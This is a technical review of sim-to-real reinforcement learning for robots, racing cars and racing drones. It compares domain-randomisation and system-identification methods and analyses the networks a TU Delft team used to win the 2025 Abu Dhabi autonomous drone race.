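System identification did as well as ASAP on easy movements. ASAP did better on hard ones, where its error came close to the 116 millimetres of a policy trained and tested in the same simulator. The learned correction to the state directly predicts the error in the simulator's next state. The correction's own errors built up over time, and policies trained with it tracked worse than policies trained without a correction.

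The system identification in this test was rather crude. It tried three values for each parameter. The centre of mass could be at its nominal position or 2 centimetres to either side, and masses and motor gains could be unchanged or 5 per cent higher or lower. If the simulators differed in anything else, no setting could have made them match.

In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of a robot's geared motors from joint angles and speeds alone, by passing the prediction error backwards through the simulator. On recordings kept out of the fit, the average position error was as low as 7.54 milliradians, against 14.20 for a model fitted on a motor test bench. On a real robot, a policy trained with the fitted motors walked 46 per cent further, averaged over ten runs, and veered off course 75 per cent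 less than a policy trained with the simulator's default motor settings. Those default settings are an easier baseline to beat than the bench model.

The evidence that ASAP beats randomisation is weaker. Gao and colleagues also retrained their policy with several strengths of random noise added to its actions in place of the learned correction. Moderate noise worked better than no retraining, but the best noisy policy still had a larger error in Genesis (given as 150 millimetres in one place and 173 in another) than ASAP's 126. As written, the noise is never negative, so it pushes every joint's command in the same direction, which is an unusual and probably weak form of randomisation. Gao and colleagues did not compare ASAP with a policy trained on wider ranges of mass, friction and delay.

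On the real robot, the retrained policy was compared only with the original policy, which had basic randomisation. Retraining cut the error from 61.2 to 50.2 millimetres for a kick, and from 159 to 112 for a one-legged balancing celebration. The celebration was not in the recordings, so the correction helped somewhat beyond the movements it was fitted to. This evidence comes from two movements, and the correction fitted to the real robot covered only the four ankle joints. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips. The motors overheated during the recordings, and two robots broke before the team settled for 100 clips and the ankles.

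In simulation, ten times as many samples improved the retrained policy by only 0.65 per cent. The length of the replay mattered more. Fitting over 1.5 seconds gave the most accurate replays, but fitting over 1 second, close to the 0.85 seconds used for the racing car, gave the best policies.

### Ranges fitted to recorded data

ASAP corrects the simulator but doesn't change the randomisation. He and Xu describe two early methods that instead use real data to choose the randomisation range. SimOpt (2019) adjusts the range until simulated runs resemble real ones, and BayRn (2021) adjusts it according to the reward that policies earn on the real robot. Both require repeatedly running half-trained policies on the robot.

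DROPO needs a single set of recordings, which Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, collect by hand-guiding the robot or running any safe policy. The method describes each parameter by a mean and a spread. For each recorded moment, it sets many simulators to the recorded state, each with parameters drawn from the current guess, and applies the recorded actions. The simulators end up in slightly different states, with an average $\bar s$ and a covariance $\Sigma$, which measures their scatter. The real next state $s$ then gets the score

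$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\det\Sigma + (s-\bar s)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\bar s)\right]$$

A search program changes the means and spreads to raise the total score. The first term lowers the score when the simulators scatter widely, and the second lowers it when the real state lies outside their scatter.

Suppose the same push moves a real box 9 centimetres half the time and 11 centimetres the other half. Minimising squared error gives parameters that always move the simulated box 10 centimetres, because any scatter adds error. The score above is highest when the simulated boxes also scatter by about 1 centimetre.

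Sensor noise also makes recordings scatter, so the method adds a constant $\epsilon$ to the variances in $\Sigma$. If $\epsilon$ is too small, the fitted range widens to account for the noise, and if it is too large, the fit treats all the scatter as noise and the range shrinks to a point.

Tiboni and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With a correct simulator, the fit recovered the masses of its four parts, and the spread fell to almost zero. They then made the torso 1 kilogram too light and kept it fixed. No single set of masses could reproduce the data, and DROPO returned wider ranges with shifted means. For example, it estimated the second part's mass at 4.7 kilograms with a spread of 0.7, while the true mass was 3.9. Policies trained on these ranges did almost as well as policies trained on the correct robot. Policies from a method that returned single values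 did much worse. BayesSim, an older method, returned spreads of about 1.5 kilograms for each mass, and its policies moved forward more slowly, as usually happens when a range is too wide.

In a test on a real robot arm, DROPO fitted five parameters of a weighted box from one 13-second recording. Its policies pushed the box closer to the target than rival methods' policies did, in some trials to within 2 centimetres. But DROPO put the box's mass at 1.065 kilograms with a spread of about a tenth of a gram, which is more precise than 13 seconds of pushing can justify, and a rival method fitted 0.826 kilograms to the same recording. Because the fitted range was so narrow, the gain in this test must have come mostly from better central values.

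This is because the fitted spread measures how much the real data vary beyond what one simulator can reproduce, not how little data there are. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, prove that a fit of this kind converges to the true parameters, with no spread, as data accumulate. They assume, among other things, that one simulator in the family matches the real machine and that no other distribution over the parameters would explain the data equally well. With little data, the fitted spread can be far narrower than the engineer's uncertainty, which Fujinami and colleagues advise covering.

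### Widening while performance holds

DORAEMON works without real data. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, look for the widest range in which the policy still succeeds often enough:

$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\; \mathcal{H}(\nu_\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{success}\mid\theta,\phi)\ge\alpha$$

Here $\nu_\phi$ is the distribution of simulators, $\theta$ is the policy's weights, and the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how spread out the distribution is. The designer defines success, for example as a return above some threshold, and chooses the required success rate $\alpha$, which was 0.5 in the experiments.

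Training starts with a narrow distribution. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm widens it by a limited step, as far as the success rate allows. It estimates the success rate under the wider distribution from existing episodes, giving more weight to those whose parameters are more likely under the wider distribution than under the current one. If the success rate falls below $\alpha$, the algorithm searches for a nearby distribution on which the policy succeeds more often.

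One of their examples is a cart that must hold its position on a slope of unknown angle. If the strongest push equals half the cart's weight, no policy can hold it on a slope steeper than 30 degrees. Assuming slopes are drawn uniformly, the training range stops widening at about plus or minus 33 degrees when the required success rate is 0.9, and at plus or minus 60 degrees when it is 0.5. In their runs, the policies learned to hold the cart on every slope where this was physically possible, at every required success rate tested.

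The definition of success determines how much speed the designer gives up. For most of the simulated robots, success meant earning about 80 per cent of an unrandomised policy's return on the nominal robot. In the cornering problem, where the best single speed is $\sqrt{1-p}$, that threshold would allow the randomisation range to grow until the speed fell to 0.8, at about plus or minus 36 per cent. The car would then take 25 per cent longer than necessary on a road with nominal grip. In tests on Hopper with three thresholds, the policy's typical return fell about as far below its best as each threshold allowed.

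The hardware test used a robot arm to push a box with an off-centre weight. The researchers varied 17 parameters, including the box's mass, the friction under it and the friction in the arm's seven joints. A push succeeded if the box stopped within 3 centimetres of the target.

| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real distance from target (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 15% | 13% | 8.1 |
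| Full range from the start | 0% | 0% | 23.3 |
| LSDR (fits the training distribution to a fixed reference range) | 38% | 47% | 7.4 |
| Automatic domain randomisation | 30% | 27% | 4.2 |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% | 2.7 |

Each real-world success rate comes from 30 pushes, so the lead over LSDR of 18 successes to 14 could be chance. The lead in simulation is based on 10,000 pushes. All ten policies trained on the full range from the start learned nothing useful. Automatic domain randomisation, the method behind OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand, widens one parameter at a time, and Tiboni and colleagues think this was too slow for 17 parameters.

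DORAEMON widened its range almost to the maximum, but the best policy came from an intermediate width, and performance dropped afterwards. The researchers saved the best policy during training and used that. They suspect that policies forget earlier skills when the range moves back to easier conditions. *HORIZON* (2026) addresses this by saving checkpoints, so that training can return to an earlier policy when a widening fails and try a finer step.

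DORAEMON varies every parameter independently, which can combine values that never occur together. Another successor, *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025), replaces the simple distributions with a neural network that can represent more complicated ones. Curtis, Li and colleagues report more robust policies in six simulated tasks and one real one.

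None of these widening methods can determine whether the real machine needs such a wide range. If a policy can handle plus or minus 36 per cent, they train it on that range, even if the true value is known to within 5 per cent.

### Conditions that change after the recording

Every method that uses real data needs a machine that already runs. The racing car had a skilled driver, and the humanoid had a randomised policy that was clumsy but could stay up. The data must also contain the effect in question. Tiboni and colleagues point out that nobody can work out the friction under an object from a recording in which it never moves.

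A recording also captures the machine on only one day, so a correction fitted to it doesn't adjust as tyres wear, batteries run down and loads change. The friction randomisation on the racing car was meant to cover this kind of change. The car's mass and weight distribution stay the same from lap to lap, so one good measurement of them is enough. Randomising the quantities that drift and measuring the rest would explain why varying friction alone worked better than varying everything.

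Randomising for a large change slows a policy considerably. In *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform*, Siegert, Ghignone and Magno (2026) raced a similar car (RoboRacer is the new name for F1TENTH) on a polished concrete floor with 30 to 39 per cent less grip than the floors it had trained on. In the cornering problem, a single speed that is safe on such a floor would make every bend on the training floors take 20 to 28 per cent longer.

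They dropped their simulator instead, because none of the policies trained in it worked on the car, even though its tyre model was fitted to real data. They trained only on the real car, on four tracks in turn, and then gave the policy 15 minutes of practice on the new floor. It isn't clear why Czechmanowski and colleagues' policies transferred from simulation and these did not.

Its laps there averaged 10.44 seconds, compared with 10.97 and 11.50 for two conventional controllers tuned for the same track. After five minutes only one of three training runs had matched the better controller, and after 15 minutes all three had beaten it. A policy that learned the new track from scratch took about 50 minutes to reach 10.62 seconds. The practice required an operator who held down a button while the car was driving itself and let go when it was about to crash.

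## One drone policy for racetracks it has never seen

The racing car needed practice on the concrete floor because its tyres had less grip there than in training. Similarly, a racing drone policy trained on one track usually crashes on another, even though the drone itself hasn't changed. The usual remedy borrows from domain randomisation, but varies the positions of the gates during training instead of the drone's mass or motors.

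The policy can observe the next gates, unlike a hidden mass, so one network could in principle fly every track nearly as fast as a specialist. The generalists that researchers have trained are slower than that.

### How a policy memorises a track

Song, Steinweg and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to fly simulated drones using inputs that included the next one, two or three gates. On a fixed track with 11 gates, their fastest laps took 8.20, 8.14 and 8.16 seconds respectively. The one-gate policy was only slightly slower because the turn after the gate it saw was the same on every lap. They then trained policies on versions of the track with randomly displaced gates and tested them on 1,000 new versions. The one-gate policy crashed on 23 per cent of these, the two-gate policy on 2.5 per cent and the three-gate policy on 2.3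 per cent.

On a fixed track, a policy always receives the same gate positions at the same point of the lap. Training rewards any rule that links those inputs to the right motor commands, even one that works on no other track. Green and colleagues took a policy trained on a figure of eight and added a gate directly on its flight path. The drone passed the new gate, then became unstable and crashed, although the correct path had not changed. Another policy turned the wrong way at the start of a track called Kidney because its training track had begun with a right turn.

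Training on several tracks in sequence doesn't solve this. Green and colleagues trained one policy on four tracks, for 125 million simulated steps each. Every time the track changed, the success rate on the earlier tracks fell to zero and did not recover, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

Moving the gates slightly during training slows the policy only a little. Song and colleagues' policy trained on displaced gates flew the original track in 8.32 seconds, 2.2 per cent slower than the specialist. Adding a reward for passing close to the centre of each gate reduced the crash rate on the displaced tracks from 2.5 to 0.6 per cent and raised the lap time to 8.48 seconds. But all the displaced tracks had the same general shape, so the policy could still memorise roughly where the course went.

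Song and colleagues also trained a policy on completely random tracks, and it finished 97.4 per cent of 1,000 new ones. They did not compare its lap times with those of specialist policies. In the hardware test, a conventional controller followed a path that a policy had produced in simulation for a known track, so the policy trained on random tracks never flew a real drone.

### Tracks that adapt to the policy

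Completely random tracks are hard to learn from because most are too difficult for a policy early in training. *Environment as Policy* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a second learning algorithm to design the tracks.

Training starts with 100 simulators, all containing the same oval track with eight gates. After every 100 updates of the racing policy, the track designer receives the position of each gate and how far the drone passed from its centre. It can then shift each gate by up to a metre horizontally and 20 centimetres vertically, and turn it by up to 6 degrees. The changes accumulate, so the tracks gradually become different from one another.

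The program ranks the 100 tracks from easiest to hardest by how many gates the drone passed, and gives the designer the full reward for tracks between the 50th and 90th percentiles. The reward shrinks towards either end, so the designer gets less for tracks that are trivial or impossible. If the drone's success rate on a track stays at zero for three tests in a row, the program resets that track to the oval.

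Wang and colleagues tested the finished policy in a detailed aerodynamic simulator on six tracks it had not trained on. They compared it with a specialist policy for each track and with a policy trained on randomly shifted gates.

| Track | Specialist lap (s) | Environment as Policy lap (s) | Difference | Success with random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 8 | 4.26 | 4.75 | +11% | 100% |
| Kidney | 4.26 | 4.94 | +16% | 100% |
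| Big S | 9.25 | 7.51 | −19% | 0% |
| 3D Figure 8 | 5.01 | 5.86 | +17% | 0% |
| 3D Big S | 10.19 | 9.76 | −4% | 0% |
| Twist | 7.44 | 10.20 | +37% | 0% |

Environment as Policy completed every track in every simulated run, and all nine laps on each of the six real tracks. It also completed a figure of eight on which two gates slid back and forth by up to 2 metres at 0.6 metres per second, though its success rate fell to 31 per cent when the gates moved at 0.75 metres per second.

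The generalist's laps took 10 per cent longer than the specialists' on average, but that figure is a poor measure of how much speed a policy loses by being general. On the two Big S tracks, the generalist was faster than the specialist. No policy can beat the best possible specialist on its own track, so those specialists fell short of the best possible, and the others may have too. Green and colleagues later trained a specialist that flew a Kidney track in 2.34 seconds, compared with 4.26 for the specialist in this experiment, although the track and drone may not have been identical.

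Part of the slowness came from the reward. When Wang and colleagues raised the reward for progress towards the next gate, lap times fell and the success rate hardly changed. At least over the range they tried, the policy had been flying more slowly than it needed to for safety.

### Many flyable tracks at once

Green and colleagues removed the track designer and trained in 96 parallel simulators, each with its own track. Training ran for 500 million steps and took two hours on one graphics card. Because every update uses data from all 96 tracks, the policy can't improve on one by getting worse on the others.

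The tracks have to be flyable, and if gates are placed at random, two of them may face each other at an angle no drone can manage. Green and colleagues' generator instead draws random points that are a minimum distance apart and fits a closed B-spline through them, which is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. It places the gates at equal distances along the curve, turns each one to face along it, and rejects any track whose gates are too close together or too near the walls. The curve guarantees that at least one smooth path goes through all the gates, though it isn't the fastest route.

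The program also has to decide when a simulator should get a new track. It looks at the rewards from the last 600 batches of flying on the current track and computes Spearman's rank correlation ρ between reward and time. This number is near 1 if the rewards keep rising, near −1 if they keep falling and near 0 if they have levelled off. At each update, the program replaces the track with probability

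$$p = \frac{1}{1+1000\,\rho^2}$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives a 0.4 per cent probability of discarding the track at each update, so a track on which the policy is still improving usually stays for a while. On a flat curve of 600 points, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.04 if the rewards vary independently. The probability is then nearly 40 per cent, and the track is usually discarded within a few updates. The rule discards tracks that the policy has mastered and tracks on which it is stuck, since both produce flat curves.

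Green and colleagues tested these choices by changing them one at a time.

- Replacing the spline generator with uniformly random gates cut the generalisation score by about half. The spline version scored 2.05 times as high.
- Switching tracks at random moments made generalisation worse, while waiting for a plateau improved it.
- A small amount of weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero and so discourages memorising, improved generalisation. Larger amounts destabilised training.

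The generator's advantage is probably smaller than 2.05 in general. People designed nine of the 40 test tracks, and the spline generator produced the other 31. Most of the test tracks, though new, came from the same family as the training tracks, which favours a policy trained on that family.

### What the score hides

Green and colleagues wanted a single number for how well a policy copes with unseen tracks, counting both crashes and speed. For each track in the test set $T$, they divide success (1 or 0) by the fastest lap time, and they average over the tracks:

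$$S = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{\tau\in T}\frac{\text{success}(\tau)}{\text{fastest lap time}(\tau)}$$

A policy that finishes every track with 6-second laps scores 0.167. A policy that laps in 4 seconds but crashes on one track in three gets the same score, although a buyer would probably not consider the two equally good. Short tracks also count for more, because a 3-second lap adds twice as much to the score as a 6-second lap.

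The generalist finished 69.8 per cent of its runs on unseen tracks. Environment as Policy, retrained for the comparison, finished 2.4 per cent, and the single-track specialists finished none. The generalist succeeded 29 times as often as Environment as Policy and also flew faster, but its score was only 7.4 times as high, which is impossible if the score was calculated from those same success rates.

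The likely explanation is how they applied the formula. Each policy flew every track 25 times, and they averaged the scores over the successful runs only. A policy that finishes a track once in 25 attempts may therefore score as high on it as one that finishes every time. Environment as Policy's 2.4 per cent is 24 successful runs out of 1,000. If those runs were spread over five or six tracks with laps of about 6 seconds, its score would be 7.4 times lower than the generalist's, which matches the reported gap. In that case the score leaves out most of the difference in reliability, and the plain success rates are the better evidence.

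It is also unclear why Environment as Policy did so badly, since it had finished all six tracks in Wang and colleagues' own test. The 40 tracks were probably harder for it, and most came from a generator it had never trained with. Green and colleagues also retrained it for at most 500 million steps, compared with Wang and colleagues' 800 million, so it may have performed below its best.

### The gap to the specialists

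Green and colleagues report that, on four standard tracks, the generalist was 14.52 per cent slower than specialists trained for each track. They divided the difference in lap time by the generalist's own lap time. Dividing by the specialist's time would show how much longer the generalist takes, which is the more natural comparison.

On the Kidney track, the specialist took 2.34 seconds per lap and the generalist about 3.2. The difference of nearly 0.9 seconds is 37 per cent of the specialist's lap time, or 27 per cent of the generalist's.

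| Track | Extra time as a share of the generalist's lap | Extra time as a share of the specialist's lap |
|---|---|---|
| SplitS | 8% | 9% |
| Kidney | 27% | 37% |
| Other two tracks, on average | 11% | 13% |
| All four, on average | 14.5% | 18% |

The gap between the generalist and the specialist varies widely around the average. On SplitS, which has two gates stacked one above the other, the generalist is almost as fast as the specialist. On Kidney, it is about as far behind as a car driven at a single speed chosen to be safe with 46 per cent less grip than nominal.

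The generalist's gap to the best possible lap is larger than 18 per cent, because the specialists were not as fast as they could have been. When Green and colleagues trained the generalist further on a single track, it converged in 23 per cent of the updates that a specialist needed from scratch, and its laps were faster than the specialist's.

The generalist does well against methods that plan rather than learn. On SplitS, with a drone model matched to earlier work, it took 5.42 seconds, while two versions of model predictive control that trade progress along the course against deviation from it took 5.67 and 5.38 seconds. The generalist did this without the track-specific tuning that engineers give those controllers.

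### Where the lost time could come from

Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung (2026), in *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?*, study tasks that switch between known phases, each with its own dynamics and rewards. They prove that a single policy that observes the current phase can exactly reproduce any set of specialists, by behaving like specialist 1 in phase 1, specialist 2 in phase 2 and so on. Any advantage the specialists have in practice must therefore come from limits on the network, the data or the training. The same argument applies to a racing policy that receives the whole layout of the track, with tracks in place of phases.

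The argument is incomplete because the drones receive only the next two gates. Suppose two tracks share those gates but then bend in opposite directions. A specialist can leave the second gate on the correct side for the coming turn. The generalist has to approach that gate without knowing where the course goes next, so it may take a middle line that is ideal for neither track. Hidden dynamics cause the same hedging, but here it ends once the drone passes a gate and receives the next one, whereas a drone's hidden mass stays hidden for the whole flight unless the policy can estimate it.

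The limited view may explain only a small part of the gap, since Song and colleagues saw no clear improvement when they increased the number of visible gates from two to three. Their gates moved around fixed positions, though, so a policy could have learned roughly where the third gate was without seeing it. Repeating their test on completely random tracks would be more informative.

Network size is a more promising explanation. When one network learns many tasks, an update that improves one task can undo progress on another, which is called a gradient conflict. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained single agents on groups of simulated tasks with humanoids, robot arms and other bodies. With a standard algorithm, agents trained on many tasks at once performed worse than agents trained on each task separately. With a much larger network for estimating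 future reward and a more stable way of training it, the multi-task agent outperformed the single-task agents. Gradient conflicts also became rarer as the network grew. These agents learn differently from the drones, which use PPO, so the result is a reason to try a bigger network for racing but doesn't show that it would work.

More training of the same kind is unlikely to help. Green and colleagues found no significant improvement in the score after 500 million steps. Changing the training method can help more. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Diverse, Unknown, and Cluttered Tracks for Robust Vision-Based Drone Racing*, trained a drone to race through gates among obstacles. When every collision ended the episode, the drone rarely flew far enough to learn about speed, and the policy became conservative. They let the simulated drone pass through obstacles at first, for a mild penalty,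 and made the obstacles solid later. The resulting policy was faster at every difficulty level and crashed about as often as one that had faced solid obstacles from the start. Both policies had to solve the same final problem, so the problem itself didn't require the slower policy's caution.

### Whether the trade-off is fundamental

Green and colleagues write that their results "argue against a strict trade-off" between performance and generalisation. Their generalist does better than Environment as Policy on unseen tracks and is also 38 per cent faster. But this comparison doesn't settle whether a strict trade-off exists. A method well inside Xu and Mannor's curve of best trade-offs for uncertain decision problems can be improved on both measures at once, whatever the curve's shape. The generalist's better results on both measures show that Environment as Policy was far from the limit,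 as Wang and colleagues' experiment with the progress reward had already suggested.

The better argument for the claim is theoretical. A single policy can see the gates, so apart from its short view ahead, it faces nothing comparable to an unknown mass that would force it to be slow. On this reading, the 18 per cent measures how well current training works. The evidence fits this reading but doesn't prove it, because nobody has trained a generalist that matches good specialists on a varied set of tracks.

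Other projects report smaller gaps under easier conditions. *Strategizing at Speed* (2026) trained one policy on four tracks for drones that race each other. On unseen tracks, it performed only marginally worse than policies trained for those tracks. *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) varied the number and placement of a drone's cameras, and the generalist's success rate was 2 per cent lower than that of specialists for single layouts. That task only requires the drone to reach a goal without a collision, so a policy can succeed without flying at the drone's limit, whereas in racing even small errors in line and timing increase the lap time.

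In practice, the generalist may be most useful as a starting point. A team arriving at a new venue could fly the generalist at once, then train a copy on that track for a quarter of the usual time and get a policy that flies faster than a specialist trained from scratch. The copy would presumably lose its skill on other tracks, but the team would still have the original.

All of this depends on accurate gate positions, which in Green and colleagues' real flights came from a motion-capture system. Yu and colleagues instead gave their drone rough positions and a depth camera, and trained it with position errors that grew as the policy improved. In a simulated factory, the drone finished all ten runs with exact positions, at a top speed of 5.1 metres per second. With errors of up to 0.6 metres in each direction, it still finished all ten, but its top speed dropped to 4.4 metres per second. With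 errors of up to 1.2 metres, it finished five. When the gate positions are uncertain, the policy again lacks exact information about the track, and it loses speed for the same reason as a policy that isn't given the drone's mass.

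## The networks that won the 2025 Abu Dhabi drone race

A racing team that knows where every gate stands can train several policies specifically for that track, ranging from safe to fast, and choose one before each heat. A team from Delft University of Technology used this approach at the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League in April 2025. Its drone won the time trial against the other autonomous drones and then beat three human world champions in knockout heats.

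### The race and the drone

The time trial covered two laps of a 170-metre course with 11 gates, for a total of 22 gates. TU Delft says its team had 13 autonomous rivals. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules from the perspective of a Korean team that finished third. Every team flew the same drone, which weighed just under a kilogram and carried one forward-facing camera and a cheap motion sensor. Unlike in the Delft group's earlier experiment, no external cameras tracked the drone's position.

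Delft's system, MonoRace, has two parts, the first of which estimates the drone's position. A neural network picks out the gates in the camera image, and software calculates the drone's position by comparing their corners with the gates' known locations. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements, merges the result with the accelerometer and gyroscope readings. The position estimate needs the gates' locations, and the control networks trained in a simulated copy of the track, although Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* states that the drone had no preloaded map of the course.

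The second part, the control network, has three layers of 64 neurons, the same size as in the earlier experiment, and turns the estimated state into four motor commands 500 times a second. The team trained it with PPO in a simulator whose parameters they had fitted to recordings of fast flights. During the competition the drone reached 28 metres per second, or about 100 kilometres per hour.

### What differed between the six networks

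The team prepared six control networks and named each after its best time in whole seconds. The fastest, M16, completed the two laps in 16.56 seconds. The safest, M23, succeeded in 38 of its 43 flights, or 88.4 per cent. The networks differed in their randomisation ranges, simulated gate size, reward and training algorithm settings.

For M23, most parameters varied by plus or minus 50 per cent, compared with a maximum of 30 per cent in the earlier experiment. The team trained M16 from the weights of M17, with narrower ranges for a few parameters. Thrust, maximum motor speed and the main drag terms varied by about 15 to 20 per cent, while most of the others still varied by 45 to 50 per cent.

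The simulated gates provide a different kind of safety margin. The simulator treats the drone as a single point, so a policy could learn to pass a few millimetres from the edge. To prevent this, the team made the simulated openings smaller than the real ones, which are 1.5 metres square. For M16, two of the gates had openings of 0.45 metres, so the drone's centre has to stay within 22.5 centimetres of the gate's centre. That leaves 52.5 centimetres to the real edge, of which about 15 are taken up by half the drone's width and the rest covers errors in the estimated position. In simulated flights on the competition track, the typical position error was about 10 centimetres.

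The reward included a direct control on speed:

$$r_{\text{progress}} = \lambda\,\min\left(\lVert p_{k-1}-g\rVert - \lVert p_k-g\rVert,\; v_{\max}\,\Delta t\right)$$

As before, $p_k$ is the drone's position at step $k$ and $g$ is the centre of the next gate. The weight $\lambda$ scales the progress reward, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. The cap $v_{\max}$ is new. If the cap is 15 metres per second, a drone that flies at 20 gets no more progress reward per second than one that flies at 15. Flying faster than the cap then increases the reward only because the drone gets the bonus for passing each gate sooner. The team introduced the cap to make the slower networks safer.

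Other terms penalised fast rotation, passing a gate off-centre, pointing the camera more than 60 degrees away from the next gate, and crashing. The team added a penalty for abrupt changes in motor commands after an early network switched the motors between minimum and maximum power until they overheated. Several of these terms probably slow the drone too, and none is related to randomisation.

### Why the networks don't show what randomisation costs

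M23's best time was about 40 per cent longer than M16's, but too much else changed to attribute the difference to the wider ranges.

| Setting | What the team did for M16 | Likely effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust, maximum motor speed, main drag terms | Ranges of about 15–20% | Faster |
| Yaw effects of the motors | All four motors share the same random values | Faster |
| Openings of gates 2 and 6 | 0.45 m | Slower at those gates |
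| Thickness of the simulated gates | Reduced to 0.8 m | Faster, because the drone can turn sooner |
| Starting weights | Those of M17 | Unclear |

The yaw row is similar to the earlier experiment with mismatched motors. If each motor's yaw effect varies separately by 50 per cent, four motors at equal speed typically leave an unbalanced turning effect equal to 58 per cent of one motor's contribution. If all four motors share the same value, the effects cancel exactly. M16 was the only network trained with shared values, so some of its speed could come from them rather than from the narrower ranges.

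Thrust limits a drone's turning as grip limits a car's, so the corner with unknown grip gives a rough idea of how much the thrust range alone could matter. A policy that must be safe with 50 per cent less thrust takes 26 per cent longer in a bend than one that must be safe with 20 per cent less. That is a large part of the 40 per cent, but a lower speed cap could also produce a difference of this size. The group's earlier experiment changed only the ranges, so it is better evidence of how much they slow a policy.

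### Crashes the simulator left out

M17, the network that won the time trial, finished five of its seven flights. Both crashes began when thrust of up to 7 g and vibration together pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit. The sensor then gave erratic values, the Kalman filter's estimate of the drone's position became wrong, and the drone flew into a gate. This happened mostly in the split-S, where the drone passes through one gate and dives back through another underneath.

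Gel pads had solved this on the earlier drones, but in Abu Dhabi the team solved it in software. The program compares each reading with the acceleration predicted by the simulator's model of the drone. When the two differ by more than 22 metres per second squared, the filter uses the prediction instead. M17 crashed in two of four flights without this correction and in none of three with it. This is weak evidence, because three successes in a row would happen one time in eight even if the crash rate were still one half. A replay of one crash is stronger evidence, because with the predicted accelerations the filter correctly traced the drone's path into the gate it hit.

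The replay is also evidence that the simulator's model of the forces stayed accurate in one of the hardest manoeuvres on the track. Those forces and the motors' response largely determine lap time, so a randomised simulator of this kind can usefully estimate how fast a network will fly.

Crashes are harder to predict because most of their causes were outside the simulator. In training, the control network receives the drone's exact state, while in flight it receives an estimate that can be badly wrong. Long camera cables also bent under acceleration and picked up interference, which corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images in ten recorded flights, two of which ended in crashes. Varying the simulated drone's thrust or inertia doesn't prepare a policy for bad state estimates or corrupted images.

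The controller affects the risk of saturating the sensor, though, because a faster network accelerates harder and shakes the sensor more. The simulator leaves out this risk, so a simulated crash rate would make the fast networks in particular look too safe.

The real crash rates are not a much better guide. M17 crashed in two of its seven flights, which is compatible with a true success rate between 29 and 96 per cent, while M23's record is compatible with a rate between 75 and 96 per cent. The flights can't establish that M23 was more reliable than M17, although it probably was.

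### From a robust network to a fast one

M16's speed depended on measurements, most of which required a drone that was already flying. Very wide randomisation is useful here because a network that tolerates errors of 50 per cent can fly before anyone has measured the drone well, and its logs provide the data for better measurements.

For example, the team estimated thrust and drag by linear regression on fast flights, and the data showed that the drag formula needed extra terms at high speed. Flights with a slow network could not have revealed this. One measurement did not require flying. The team removed the propellers, threw the drone into the air spinning, and used the gyroscope readings to work out how its uneven weight distribution coupled its rotations.

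The camera's mounting angle is another example. An error of 2 degrees misplaces a gate 10 metres away by 35 centimetres, nearly the whole margin that M16's smallest simulated gates allowed. To correct the angle, a program draws the gates where they should appear in images from a recorded flight, then adjusts the angles until the drawn gates overlap the ones the vision network found. In ten simulated flights, this cut errors of up to 2 degrees to an average of 0.7 degrees or less about each axis.

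With better measurements, the team could retrain from an existing network and narrow the ranges that limited speed. Fujinami and colleagues' bound, which multiplies each parameter's variance by its sensitivity, helps to explain why narrowing only a few ranges is enough. Narrowing a range from 50 to 20 per cent cuts the variance by a factor of six, and narrowing it to 15 per cent cuts it by a factor of eleven. This should save a lot of lap time for thrust, which limits every turn, but narrowing the range of a parameter that hardly affects the lap would save almost nothing and remove some protection against measurement error.

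Retraining also risks losing the old network's tolerance outside the new ranges, because nothing in the new training preserves it. Green and colleagues' racing drones completely forgot earlier tracks when their training moved on. M16 may therefore cope worse than M17 with a drone that has 30 per cent less thrust than expected, but the team still had M17 and could go back to it.

### Choosing a network by what a crash costs

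A human pilot can decide to take more risks in the middle of a race, but a trained network flies the same way whether it is ahead or behind. The team therefore has to decide how much risk to take when it chooses which network to load.

In the time trial, each team had two 15-minute slots per round, and only its best time counted. A crash used up a little time and perhaps required repairs, but an earlier good run still counted. If M17 finishes 71 per cent of its flights and gets just one attempt in each slot, both attempts fail only 8 per cent of the time. Azhari and colleagues' team reasoned similarly. Their times improved from 44.3 seconds in the quarter-final to 39.0 and then 36.8 in the final. After recording that last time, they raised the planned top speed from about 12 to 14 metres per second, a speed they had never tested. The drone flew the first lap a second faster but crashed at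 the 12th gate, and they still finished third.

A knockout heat allows no second attempt, which seems to favour the safe network. But a slow network that finishes can still lose. Suppose a rival's time falls between those of a fast and a slow network, and a crash loses the heat. The fast network wins whenever it finishes. The slow one wins only if it finishes and the rival doesn't:

$$\text{choose the fast network if}\quad p_{\text{fast}} > p_{\text{slow}}\,(1-q)$$

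Here $p_{\text{fast}}$ and $p_{\text{slow}}$ are the chances that the fast and slow networks finish, and $q$ is the chance that the rival does. With finishing rates of 71 per cent for M17 and 88 per cent for M23, the fast network is the better choice whenever the rival finishes more than about one race in five. Against the human champions, the team used M16, which set its fastest time in a heat against the pilot Killian Rousseau.

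M23 becomes the better choice if the rival is slower than both networks. Azhari and colleagues' drone took more than 36 seconds, so M23 would have beaten it comfortably, and loading M16 would only have added risk.

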